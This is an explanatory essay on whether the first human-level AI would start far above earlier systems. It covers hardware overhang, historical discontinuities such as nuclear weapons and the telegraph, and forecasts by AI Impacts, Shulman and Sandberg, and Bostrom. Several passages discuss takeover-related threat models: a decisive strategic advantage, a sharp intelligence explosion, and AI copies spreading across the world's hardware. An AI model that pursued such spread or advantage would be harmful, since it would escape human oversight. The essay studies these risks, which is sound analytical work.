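# Would the first human-level AI start far above earlier systems?

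## What would it mean for the first human-level AI to start high?

Human-level AI is software that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as a capable person. A similar term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Much of the debate about such a system concerns when it might arrive, but there are also the questions of how much of it there would be at first, how fast it would run and what it would cost. Since around 2010, some forecasters have argued that spare computing power would already be available when it arrived, so it would start far above every earlier system.

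Two imagined cases show how widely the starting point could vary. In one, a laboratory builds software that matches a skilled engineer, but a single copy takes up a whole supercomputer and works at a person's pace. The laboratory has gained the equivalent of one engineer for the price of a supercomputer, and most of its customers keep using last year's weaker, much cheaper systems. In the other, the same software needs so little computing power that existing data centres can run a million copies on the first day, each ten times as fast as a person. Together, those copies do the work of ten million people. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, according to *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

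The software is equally able in both scenarios, but they differ in how much computing power one copy needs relative to how much the world has already built.

### Training, inference and copies

In AI, compute means computing power. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and rate a chip by how many it performs each second. Most AI compute comes from graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations at once. A large data centre holds thousands of them.

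Developers use this compute for training and inference. Training produces a model by running it on enormous numbers of examples and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference is running the finished model to get work from it. Training happens once, however many people later use the model, while every answer requires more compute for inference.

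Language models read and write in tokens, which are units of text a little shorter than a word on average. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from USCC, a US government commission on China, gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may split into "un", "believe" and "able". Tokens also allow a rough comparison with people. Epoch AI puts human thought at about 380 words a minute, which over an eight-hour day is about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens.

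A copy is one running instance of a model, with its own task and its own working memory. All copies use the same weights, so a new copy doesn't need its own training. Staff at the companies that build AI already use copies in their everyday work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, users at the 99th percentile for Codex, the company's coding agent, regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. That requires at least three agents running at once for part of the day.

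### Four ways to start high

A new AI system starts high if, when it first appears, it is far above earlier systems on a measure people care about, instead of reaching that level in small steps. It could have more copies, run each copy faster, cost less, or think better than earlier systems.

Three of these roughly match the collective, speed and quality superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares them to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking more cakes, baking each cake faster, or baking better ones. The guide also explains why number and speed are not interchangeable. A person running at ten times normal speed finds a single fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one, because the job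 does not divide well.

Low cost should be listed separately, because someone has to pay to run a million copies. A copy that costs more to run than an expert's salary will do only the few jobs where no expert is available. At a few cents an hour, it would be worth using even for jobs that nobody would hire a person to do.

The number of copies, their speed and their cost all depend on how fast chips produce tokens. Suppose a cluster produces 2.4 billion tokens in eight hours. At 240,000 tokens per human working day, that equals 10,000 days of human thought. The cluster could run 10,000 copies at human speed, or 1,000 copies at ten times that speed if the chips can run each copy that fast. If the cluster costs $50,000 to run for those eight hours, each human-equivalent day costs $5 either way. The conversion between human and machine tokens is rough, though. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5,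 OpenAI's 2025 model, translates text with far fewer tokens than the human figure implies, while Epoch's estimates for software tasks range from about 3 to more than 30 times the human figure.

The argument from spare hardware concerns how many copies of the first system could run, how fast and at what cost. It relies on a hardware overhang, which means that the machines needed to run many powerful AI systems already exist when the software for the first one is finished. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, describes the first system in this situation as overpowered because its owners can cheaply duplicate it, run it at high speed or otherwise scale it up.

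Quality of thought depends much more on the software, but spare chips can also improve it somewhat. Developers can now get better answers from a model by letting it use more compute on intermediate steps before it replies. Bengio and colleagues call this inference-time scaling and credit it with large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Still, showing that a million copies could run on day one does not show that any of them would be smarter than the previous year's best system.

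### Measuring a jump

One way to measure how far the first human-level AI starts above earlier systems is in years of past progress. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes a measure substantially above its past trend. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate.

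AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) works through the arithmetic. A measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have really gone by, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In general:

size in years = (gain since the last record ÷ past gain per year) − years since the last record

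Because of the subtraction, a field that stands still for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress overnight has a discontinuity of zero, as AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* points out. The group records discontinuities of ten years or more, and calls those of a hundred years or more "large".

Computer chess illustrates the possible scale of such a jump. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another on standard hardware and publishes their Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses. AI Impacts' page on AGI finds a discontinuity in these ratings in 2007, worth a bit over five years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' later *Historic trends in chess AI* dates the jump to 2008 and puts it at four years. Both figures fall below AI Impacts' ten-year bar, and the jump stands out only because the rest of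 the record is so regular. Part of the jump came from existing programs that improved as soon as they ran on faster hardware. At about the time a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, the association moved some programs to a much faster computer, and the average program on its list gained 120 points. Ratings from other organisations, which had not changed their machines, rose by roughly 120 points less.

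This method doesn't work for a measure with no history. The number of human-level AI systems will go from zero to one on some day, which amounts to infinitely many years of progress but is uninformative. AI Impacts sets such cases aside, and doubts that technologies start high on any measure of real interest. A useful test needs a measure with a history, such as how much research a budget can buy.

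### Fast progress without a jump

People often confuse the speed of progress with its smoothness. Suppose a laboratory releases one model a year and tracks two quantities. The first is the number of human-equivalent workers its chips can run. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of running AI that does what a person does in a working day, on tasks the AI can do. The second is the longest job that a single copy can finish without help. The numbers are invented.

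| Year | Human-equivalent workers | Longest job one copy can finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 hour |
| 2 | 4,000 | 2 hours |
| 3 | 16,000 | 3 hours |
| 4 | 64,000 | 4 hours |
| 5 | 256,000 | 5 hours |
| 6 | 1,024,000 | 30 hours |

The workforce quadruples every year, growing about a thousandfold in five years without a discontinuity. Anyone who extended the trend in year 5 would have predicted a million workers in year 6. The other column changes far less over the whole period, yet it contains a discontinuity of 24 years, because a gain of 25 hours that would have taken 25 years at the old rate of one hour a year took only one. Both figures describe the same model on the same day, so whether it started high depends on which measure one uses.

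In real cases too, the size of a jump depends on the measure used and the curve drawn through past data. In energy released per unit weight of explosive, AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons were a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but weak evidence suggests they brought no clear progress in energy per dollar. The *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was around 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead on a steeper, hyperbolic curve through the same data.

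A discontinuity measured in years is also very hard to achieve where progress is fast. To show a ten-year discontinuity in year 6, the workforce in the table would have to grow about four-million-fold in one year, the equivalent of eleven years of quadrupling. Analysts of current AI therefore measure leads in months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. On that index, Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

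It is often hard to tell at the time whether a gain of this kind is a single jump or the start of a steeper climb. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises this question about Mythos Preview. As a working rule, AI Impacts' researchers switch to a new, faster trend only at the third data point, after two surprises in a row.

By that standard, the arrival of reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, looks like a change in the pace of progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score on a broad index of AI capabilities has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the technique. There may also have been a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds both a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as fast on three measures, but no acceleration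 on a fourth, which Epoch AI built from a benchmark called WeirdML V2.

A discontinuity also differs from an intelligence explosion, in which human-level AI speeds up the improvement of AI so much that the curve of progress becomes almost vertical. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats the two as independent and draws all four combinations. Progress could accelerate enormously without ever jumping off its existing curve. A first human-level system could also start high because a great many chips were already available to run it, and then improve at an ordinary rate.

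If the first human-level AI started far above earlier systems, people would lose much of the time they would otherwise have to notice problems in weaker versions and prepare. One project would also presumably make the jump before the others, and AI Impacts judges that a single party could arguably gain a decisive strategic advantage only if there were a large discontinuity of some kind.

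## Do important new technologies usually start high?

One way to judge whether human-level AI would start high is to look at how other technologies began. In February 2018, AI Impacts published a list of reasons to expect a discontinuity around the arrival of AGI. One entry, "Starting high", makes an argument about new technologies in general. Announcing the list in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Katja Grace (2018) wrote that she did not yet find any of the arguments very compelling. She suspected she was missing something, because many people who had thought about the subject gave a sudden takeoff substantial odds.

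### The argument

AI Impacts begins with the low base rate of discontinuities, meaning that a single advance rarely brings more than about ten years' worth of past progress on a measure people care about. The argument is that this base rate does not cover new kinds of thing, because AI Impacts leaves measures with no history out of its count. The first roller coaster, for example, took "most joy caused by a roller coaster" from zero to some positive amount, and the count doesn't show how large such first steps tend to be. Since these first steps have no past progress to compare with, AI Impacts judges whether a starting point is high by its effect on society.

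Some characteristics of new technologies start high. The first aeroplane did not fly far, fast or high, but it was already 40 feet wide, and people had not worked up to that width from tiny aeroplanes. An aeroplane's width matters little to society, but if an unimportant characteristic can start high, perhaps an important one can too.

AI Impacts then gives three reasons why AGI might be especially likely to start high:

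- AGI would be the first member of an unusually novel class, so it is more likely than most inventions to begin measures that have no history.
- Fully developed AGI would be far above anything that exists now on many measures, so the most basic working version might be as well.
- AGI might not come in versions that work, but work badly.

The second reason, that important new technologies usually start high, has little historical support. AI Impacts knew of no tendency for technologies that became very important to begin with larger jumps, although it had not looked for one. People are also evidence against it, because if an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a person, people show that lesser general intelligences can function.

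AI Impacts says it does not understand the case for the third reason well enough to explain it. One guess is that early versions of AGI would be as useless as half a word processor, so years of steady progress would produce nothing useful until the system was nearly complete. That guess looks weak now that developers sell a long series of general-purpose models that do some kinds of work well and fail at others, which is roughly what a working but poor version of AGI would look like.

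### The reply

AI Impacts' main objection is that a new characteristic cannot matter much without also moving some older and broader measure. If AGI arrived with a new trait strong enough to transform the economy, the ability to turn resources into profit would also jump. People have been improving that ability for a very long time, so the jump would be an ordinary discontinuity in an existing trend, which is rare. If no broader measure jumped, the new trait would be about as unimportant as the width of the first aeroplane.

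There is also an economic reason to expect broad measures to move smoothly. AI Impacts imagines that guns fire bullets at only 100 metres per second, but would become a hundred times more useful once bullets passed 500. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build the faster gun. Buyers would then get a much better gun at a much higher price, so bullet speed would jump but value for money would not. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests a related explanation. If costs fall a little every year, a project that is a great deal this year was already a good deal last year, and someone would have done it then. New inventions could still be suddenly very good, but only if they were also very expensive.

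### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of a technology that started high. Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

Nuclear weapons look much more ordinary on cost. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares prices in 2014 dollars. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton around 1920, and ammonium nitrate, another common explosive, cost about $5,600 for the same energy. By the end of 1946, the United States had spent about $20 billion on the Manhattan Project and built nine bombs, each equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT. That is $111,000 per ton of TNT equivalent. Even excluding development, an extra bomb cost about $335 million,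 or $16,800 per ton. Nuclear explosives became cheap only later, with AI Impacts' very rough figure for a 2013 plan to build 3,000 weapons at $400 per ton.

The first nuclear bombs were far lighter than conventional explosives of the same power but apparently no cheaper, as AI Impacts' reply would predict. The evidence on cost is weak, though. The figure for the cost of an extra bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked a pilot whether he knew what his bomb had cost. The TNT price covers only the explosive, not the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts also found no long record of explosive prices, so it could not calculate a discontinuity in cost.

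Energy per dollar may also be too narrow a measure. Grace points out that a nuclear attack needs one plane, while an attack with small bombs needs many, and that planes and crews seem to cost much more than the bombs they carry. The cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen abruptly even if the cost of explosive energy did not.

The idea that people take up good deals early also doesn't fit nuclear weapons well. A few years before the first bomb, even physicists did not generally think one was possible, so nobody had considered the investment and turned it down. Once governments took the possibility seriously, they judged it worth a significant share of national income. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that scientists seem to have discovered nuclear weapons after they were already worth building. Such a late discovery can produce a jump in value as well as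 in technical performance.

### Aeroplanes and the telegraph

Aeroplanes started low on every measure except size. The Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour and could fly only hundreds of feet. By 1909, the fastest ocean liners averaged about that speed. Grace calculates that if the Wrights' aeroplane could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Later progress was fairly smooth too. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976. In 1956, the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, was 19 years ahead of the trend.

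However, aeroplanes did produce a very large jump in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic at an average of around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that the jump was equal to about 350 years of progress in crossing speed. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, and at a higher rate than ships, but these gains made no difference to Atlantic travel until an aeroplane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so, and then they all took effect at once.

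The telegraph is a harder case for AI Impacts' reply, because it started high on a broad measure that people cared about. Before 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The first transatlantic cable sent a 98-word message in 16 hours. For a message of 140 characters, AI Impacts calculates a discontinuity of 2,085 years. AI Impacts says that older, broader measures should jump when a new trait matters, as this one did, but it also expects such jumps to be very rare.

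The cable was poor in other ways. A ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed completely after about three weeks. It took another eight years to lay a working replacement.

Korzekwa (2022) argues in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that new technologies nearly always begin in a form that has little practical use. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient. The first laser produced a spot too dim to photograph for publication. Inventors racing to reach a milestone sacrifice qualities the milestone doesn't require, so the first aeroplane to cross an ocean has the necessary range but few other useful qualities.

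Korzekwa considers the nuclear bomb the clearest exception. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and with very scarce materials, so its engineers solved many practical problems before testing anything. He thinks that without that pressure they would probably have built a useless test device first.

Poor first versions often improve very fast. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, and about every six months for more than 15 years after the laser was invented in 1960. If AI follows the same pattern, a major new capability would first appear in a generally poor system and then improve very rapidly. Korzekwa makes an exception for efforts on the scale of a multi-billion-dollar state project, whose first version might already be dangerous. He describes the four patterns he lists as impressions, and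 thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts' historical study of discontinuities, which it finished expanding in 2020, estimates how common they are. The researchers collected possible cases from their own knowledge, online searches and the public. Discover magazine reported that they offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. For each case, they looked for measures with usable data and calculated the size of any jumps. They called a jump robust if it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

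The study covers 38 trends, and 20 of them contain at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Of the 88 such jumps, 39 were of a century or more. Many come from patchy records in which the trend was never clear. Only ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century. They were the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge in New York, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

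The jumps cluster in particular kinds of measure:

| Kind of measure | Example | Trends studied | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature of a product | Size of ships | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Single technical feature | Brightness of artificial light | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
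| All others | Total books produced | 8 | 5 | 4 |

The jumps are mostly in features that were only part of what people cared about, which fits AI Impacts' reply. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was around one mile, but it carried a small payload and could hit only targets the size of a city.

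The evidence is thinnest for the broad measures that matter most to the reply. Only six trends measure how well a product did its main job. Very few measure overall value for money, and the data for the two clearest examples, the price of books and the cost of explosives, are too poor to settle the question. The claim that broad measures move smoothly therefore still relies heavily on the economic reasoning about guns and good deals.

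The researchers also looked for trends with jumps, so we cannot tell from their sample how common jumps are in general. About a third of the trends contain a robust jump of a century or more, a share that AI Impacts treats as a loose upper limit for similar trends. The average trend had about one chance in a thousand of such a jump in any given year. Even so, these jumps account for 14% of all the progress in the study. Grace concluded that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, but still not very common. She also noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the time of one of those changes.

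*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) avoids this selection problem by taking every major type of technology in seven markets, 36 in all, and recording whether each entered above or below the market leader on the main measure of performance. Of the cases in which a new technology overtook the leader, only 8% involved a newcomer firm whose technology had started out worse. The other 92% include technologies that started ahead and technologies that started behind but were improved by established firms, so the figure does not show what share started ahead. The study's categories also do not distinguish a technology that enters 5% above the leader from one that enters 500% above it.

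### Are the first inventions in a field jumpier?

Some people who expect a discontinuity accept that mature technologies improve smoothly, but argue that the first few key inventions in a field bring much larger jumps. The early steps towards an aeroplane that could fly more than a few kilometres were large and sudden, while a new airliner today is only slightly better than the last one. The period of large jumps would come just before human-level AI if it depends on a few insights that nobody has had yet, but that period is mostly over if developers can reach human-level AI by enlarging the kind of model they already build.

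The historical record only partly supports the view that important new technologies start high. Nuclear weapons fit it well, since physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission. But in most of the other large jumps, the technology was already years old. Operators had used the telegraph on land before anyone laid a cable across the Atlantic, and Germany was launching large rockets in 1942, 15 years before the first intercontinental missile. In the airspeed records, the only large jump came 53 years after the first flight. Sood and Tellis also found that older technologies often improve in spurts. Gas discharge lighting fell behind arc discharge and stagnated for almost 20 years before a substantial improvement put it back in front.

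The 1957 jump was predictable in principle. A ballistic missile coasts without power for most of its flight, so it must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace notes that anyone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have forecast a jump in weapon delivery speed once rockets had the range. This suggests that AI could also jump when a familiar technology passes a threshold, without a new insight.

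The online discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* raises the possibility that if human-level AI is a larger version of existing systems, it may resemble ships and buildings more than bombs or lasers. Record building heights have tracked the limits of technology very poorly, because they depended on who wanted to build something tall and could pay for it. The first human-level AI could likewise be unusually large because someone chose to spend far more than anyone had before. One participant doubts that this will happen with AI, because the capabilities that worry people are much more valuable than height, so developers have more reason to pursue them as soon as they can.

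### What would change AI Impacts' mind?

AI Impacts said the argument would be more convincing with an example of a technology that started high on an interesting measure without affecting any broader one, historical data showing that valuable technologies tend to start high or produce discontinuities, or a new argument for treating AGI as a special case.

Nuclear weapons come closest to meeting the first condition, because they were clearly important but brought no clear jump in energy per dollar. They are not an exception, though, if they suddenly lowered the cost of destroying a city, and nobody seems to have compiled the figures needed to check this.

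The historical evidence is mixed. The 2020 study found more jumps than Grace had expected, but Korzekwa's examples suggest that first versions are usually poor. AI Impacts last updated its page on AGI in May 2020, a month after the study, and still judged it unlikely that any technology starts high on an interesting measure. The page still gave the older count of about five verified discontinuities, so that judgement may not reflect the full results.

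As a separate test for AI itself, AI Impacts said it would expect more discontinuities around AGI if recent AI progress included at least one jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress, on a measure that people had already been working to improve. Its own studies found no such jump in chess, or in image recognition up to 2012, though the image data covered only two earlier years. The seven-month lead that Epoch AI found for Claude Mythos Preview in cybersecurity is far too small to qualify. Because ten-year jumps are so hard to achieve in a field that moves this fast, their absence is weak evidence that AI progress will stay smooth.

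The spare-hardware argument is the most promising candidate for the third condition. It was not new in 2018, and AI Impacts had already rejected a version of it, arguing that new software would only replace slightly worse software on the same machines. But AI Impacts also thought it more plausible that it had failed to understand a stronger form of this argument than of the others. The historical cases are a poor guide to this argument because engineers had to build every bomb and lay every cable, while human-level software could run on existing chips as soon as it worked.

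## Why would slow software progress leave spare hardware?

The first human-level AI can start with a large advantage over earlier systems in numbers, speed or cost only if plenty of hardware is available to run it when the software first works. Nobody would build that hardware for software that did not yet exist, so proponents of the argument need another reason for it to be there. They point out that computers have become cheaper at a fairly steady pace for decades, while ideas for AI have come slowly and irregularly.

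### The argument in steps

Shulman and Sandberg (2010) begin their argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* with an older forecast by several writers, including the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. The forecast was that processing power greater than the human brain's would be inexpensive within a few decades, and that researchers would then probably develop human-level software within another two decades. Human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060.

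Critics usually attack the second step, according to Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of the Munich talk. Owning an amazing computer does not tell anyone how to run a mind on it. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if these critics were right and the software came late:

1. Hardware keeps getting cheaper at a steady rate, whether or not AI researchers make progress.
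2. Human-level software depends on rare insights, and adding more researchers does little to hurry them.
3. Hardware therefore passes the level needed to run one human-level copy cheaply long before the software exists.
4. Once the software is finished, its owners can use the surplus hardware at once to run many copies, fast copies or enlarged copies with more compute each.

In support of the second premise, Sandberg suggests that 10,000 people researching for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working on the same problem for ten years. Some work has to happen in order, because researchers cannot design the next experiment until they have the results of the last one. Sandberg also notes that by 2010, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as radically.

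### How the delay turns into copies

Suppose that the hardware a dollar buys doubles every two years. Call the moment when one copy costs as much to run as a person's wages "human parity". If the software arrives later than that, then:

copies for the price of one person = 2^(years of delay ÷ 2)

If the software arrives two years after parity, a laboratory can run two copies for the cost of one person. After ten years it can run 32, and after 20 years 1,024. A laboratory that could have paid for 1,000 copies at parity could run about a million 20 years later on the same budget. If the software arrives four years before parity, each copy costs as much as four people.

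The result depends heavily on how fast hardware improves. If the doubling time is three years instead of two, a 20-year delay leaves room for only about 100 copies.

The owners could also run fewer copies faster, or use a thousandfold surplus to run one copy with a thousand times the compute. It is much harder to predict what the enlarged copy could do. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) uses an invented rule in which each doubling of hardware adds 20 IQ points. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would add 200 points. Even the first 20 points beyond the smartest person might be enough to solve scientific problems that had defeated thousands of researchers. AI Impacts says that nobody knows how a general AI would improve with more hardware.

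Computer chess gives reason for caution about enlarged copies. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, shows that the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially. However, each Elo gain of a given size multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so a steady rise can still represent a large practical gain. More broadly, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), suggests that thinking may run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity. He says this could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite having bigger brains than people.

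### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

Shulman and Sandberg concluded that when human-level AI arrives is linked to how abruptly it arrives. They used "singularity" to mean the arrival of human-level AI followed by an intelligence explosion.

People who think the software is fairly easy should expect an early singularity, around the time the largest projects can afford the hardware. In that case, Sandberg expects the first system to run on the future equivalent of a leading supercomputer or Google's servers. Its owners would have little computing power left for more copies, so the intelligence explosion could at first grow only as fast as the hardware. Sandberg takes that to be roughly the pace of Moore's law, the trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

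People who think the software is very hard should expect a late singularity. By then, hardware would have been improving for years after matching the human brain, so the first system would start with a lot of spare hardware and the intelligence explosion could be sharp. Sandberg finds it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth.

This conclusion might not hold. Hardware might stop getting cheaper while researchers are still looking for the software. The software that finally works might also need far more compute than a brain, so hardware would reach parity for it much later than expected. And an early arrival could be sharp if somebody found an unusually efficient design. The dilemma is therefore a good guide only when hardware keeps improving and the software needs about as much compute as forecasters expected.

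Sandberg considers the late case dangerous because it would probably come with little warning. Years of disappointing AI research would make a breakthrough seem unlikely while the overhang grew. After the breakthrough, the leading project would have a strong advantage and a reason to compromise on safety. He suggests removing obstacles to AI software early, or developing brain emulation sooner, which means copying the structure of a particular brain into software. Neither is easy, and emulation could have its own overhang if neuroscience progressed slowest. He also mentions slowing Moore's law, but doubts that anyone would want to.

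### From Moravec to Bostrom

The two halves of the argument come from opposite sides of an old dispute. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy jokingly said the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec, who had been working on computer vision in the early 1970s, thought the machines were hugely inadequate.

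If McCarthy was right, every later improvement in hardware added to the overhang. Moravec expected no such gap. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI improves as quickly as researchers get faster machines, and predicted that cheap computers would match the brain in the 2020s. Shulman and Sandberg combined Moravec's confidence in hardware with something like McCarthy's view of software.

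Moravec's paper describes one way spare hardware could arise. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain, and their successors would pass it within a decade. He thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to do what any person could do, so human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. If builders waited that long, the largest computers could run a great many copies of the first human-like machine as soon as it appeared.

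Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, argues that developers would not wait for the hardware to fall to $1,000. At that price, an AI that worked 40 hours a week for a few years would cost $0.16 an hour, several hundred times less than it could earn. She expects someone to build the AI by the time the hardware costs about $1 million, which on her price trend is a bit over a decade earlier. The same reasoning explains why sudden good deals are rare in other technologies. If she is right, the overhang would be much smaller than Moravec's pricing implies.

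Bostrom made his own early forecast from the brain's compute and Moore's law, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. By 2014 he was more concerned with what would happen after human-level AI arrived. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, from the reading-group series on *Superintelligence*, summarises his model:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort people or machines put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance, because a project might grow by several factors of ten just by buying more machines. Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise after AI reaches the human level, as the new abilities attract investment and the AI begins to help. He concludes that going from human-level AI to radical superintelligence would probably take between minutes and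 years, instead of decades.

An overhang is therefore only one of several reasons for fast growth in Bostrom's book, and plays a smaller part there than in Shulman and Sandberg's talk. *Why We Need Friendly AI* describes a more dramatic "computing overhang", in which copies of an AI spread across the world's cheap hardware until they outnumber people, and may think thousands or millions of times faster than people do. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a later guide in the same series, Bostrom argues that people probably shouldn't celebrate advances in computer hardware.

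### Different meanings of "overhang"

Writers now use "overhang" for several different things. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a post on an AI discussion forum, reports that its author's friends defined hardware overhang in various ways. The most common definition was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post argues that this definition is useless because developers with arbitrarily good methods could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so whether there is enough hardware depends on their methods.

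The main meanings that remain are:

- Cheap running. This is the sense used so far, and it comes from AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018). AI Impacts contrasts it with a world where the software comes before cheap hardware, so powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare.
- Room to scale up training. Developers could quickly make their largest training runs much bigger. The forum author thinks this would be the best standard definition of "compute overhang".
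- Room for better designs. Known or easily found ideas would produce much more intelligence from the same compute.
- Unused capability. An existing model can do more than its users have so far got out of it, and better instructions or tools would bring this out. People often call this a capability overhang.

The first two are easy to confuse because both involve spare compute. *Are we in an AI overhang?* is about training. It uses an estimate of $5 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and mentions that the driverless-car company Waymo was raising $2 billion at a time. A company with that much money could pay for a training run 400 times as expensive, but it might not be able to run many copies of the resulting model, which may need much more compute for every answer. Conversely, a developer that has spent all it can on training could still be able to run a huge number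 of copies of the finished model.

A reply to the forum post defines overhang differently before and after human-level AI. Beforehand, there is an overhang if a new algorithm could produce human-level AI while developers could still make training runs larger. Afterward, the overhang is how much more intelligence AI researchers could soon get from the same compute by improving the AI's design.

From here on, hardware overhang means only cheap running.

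### Does software progress depend on hardware?

Shulman and Sandberg's argument depends on hardware improving quickly while software lags behind. If better hardware also speeds up the search for software, the lag shrinks and leaves less spare hardware. In the worked example, cutting the delay from 20 years to six reduces the number of copies of the AI from about 1,000 to eight.

Sandberg calls the link between better hardware and better software weak in many fields "but not non-existent", and cites large improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision that came from better hardware. Faster machines also let researchers use larger datasets and evolve new algorithms, and cheap computers draw more clever people into computer science. Still, he judged in 2010 that software improvements often brought bigger jumps than hardware did.

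Moravec had argued that AI progress was linked much more closely to computing power. For decades, AI researchers worked with computers that ran at about 1 MIPS, or a million instructions per second. Once their machines grew faster in the 1990s, robots began to do things that had seemed impossible, such as driving long distances at speed. Similarly, at 10 MIPS, programs for reading printed text relied on hand-written descriptions of letter shapes, but above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

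The economist Robin Hanson questioned this evidence in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought computing power was the main limit there, and had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much the program knew. Progress that tracked hardware in chess, vision and speech is therefore weak evidence about progress on those other problems.

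In reply, Moravec built a small model. A researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. If human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, then 1,000 researchers with a workstation each reach that speed in year 20. If managers fire half the researchers and spend the savings on hardware, the remaining 500 could reach it in year 19. Ten researchers, each with a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, could have enough computing power in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time.

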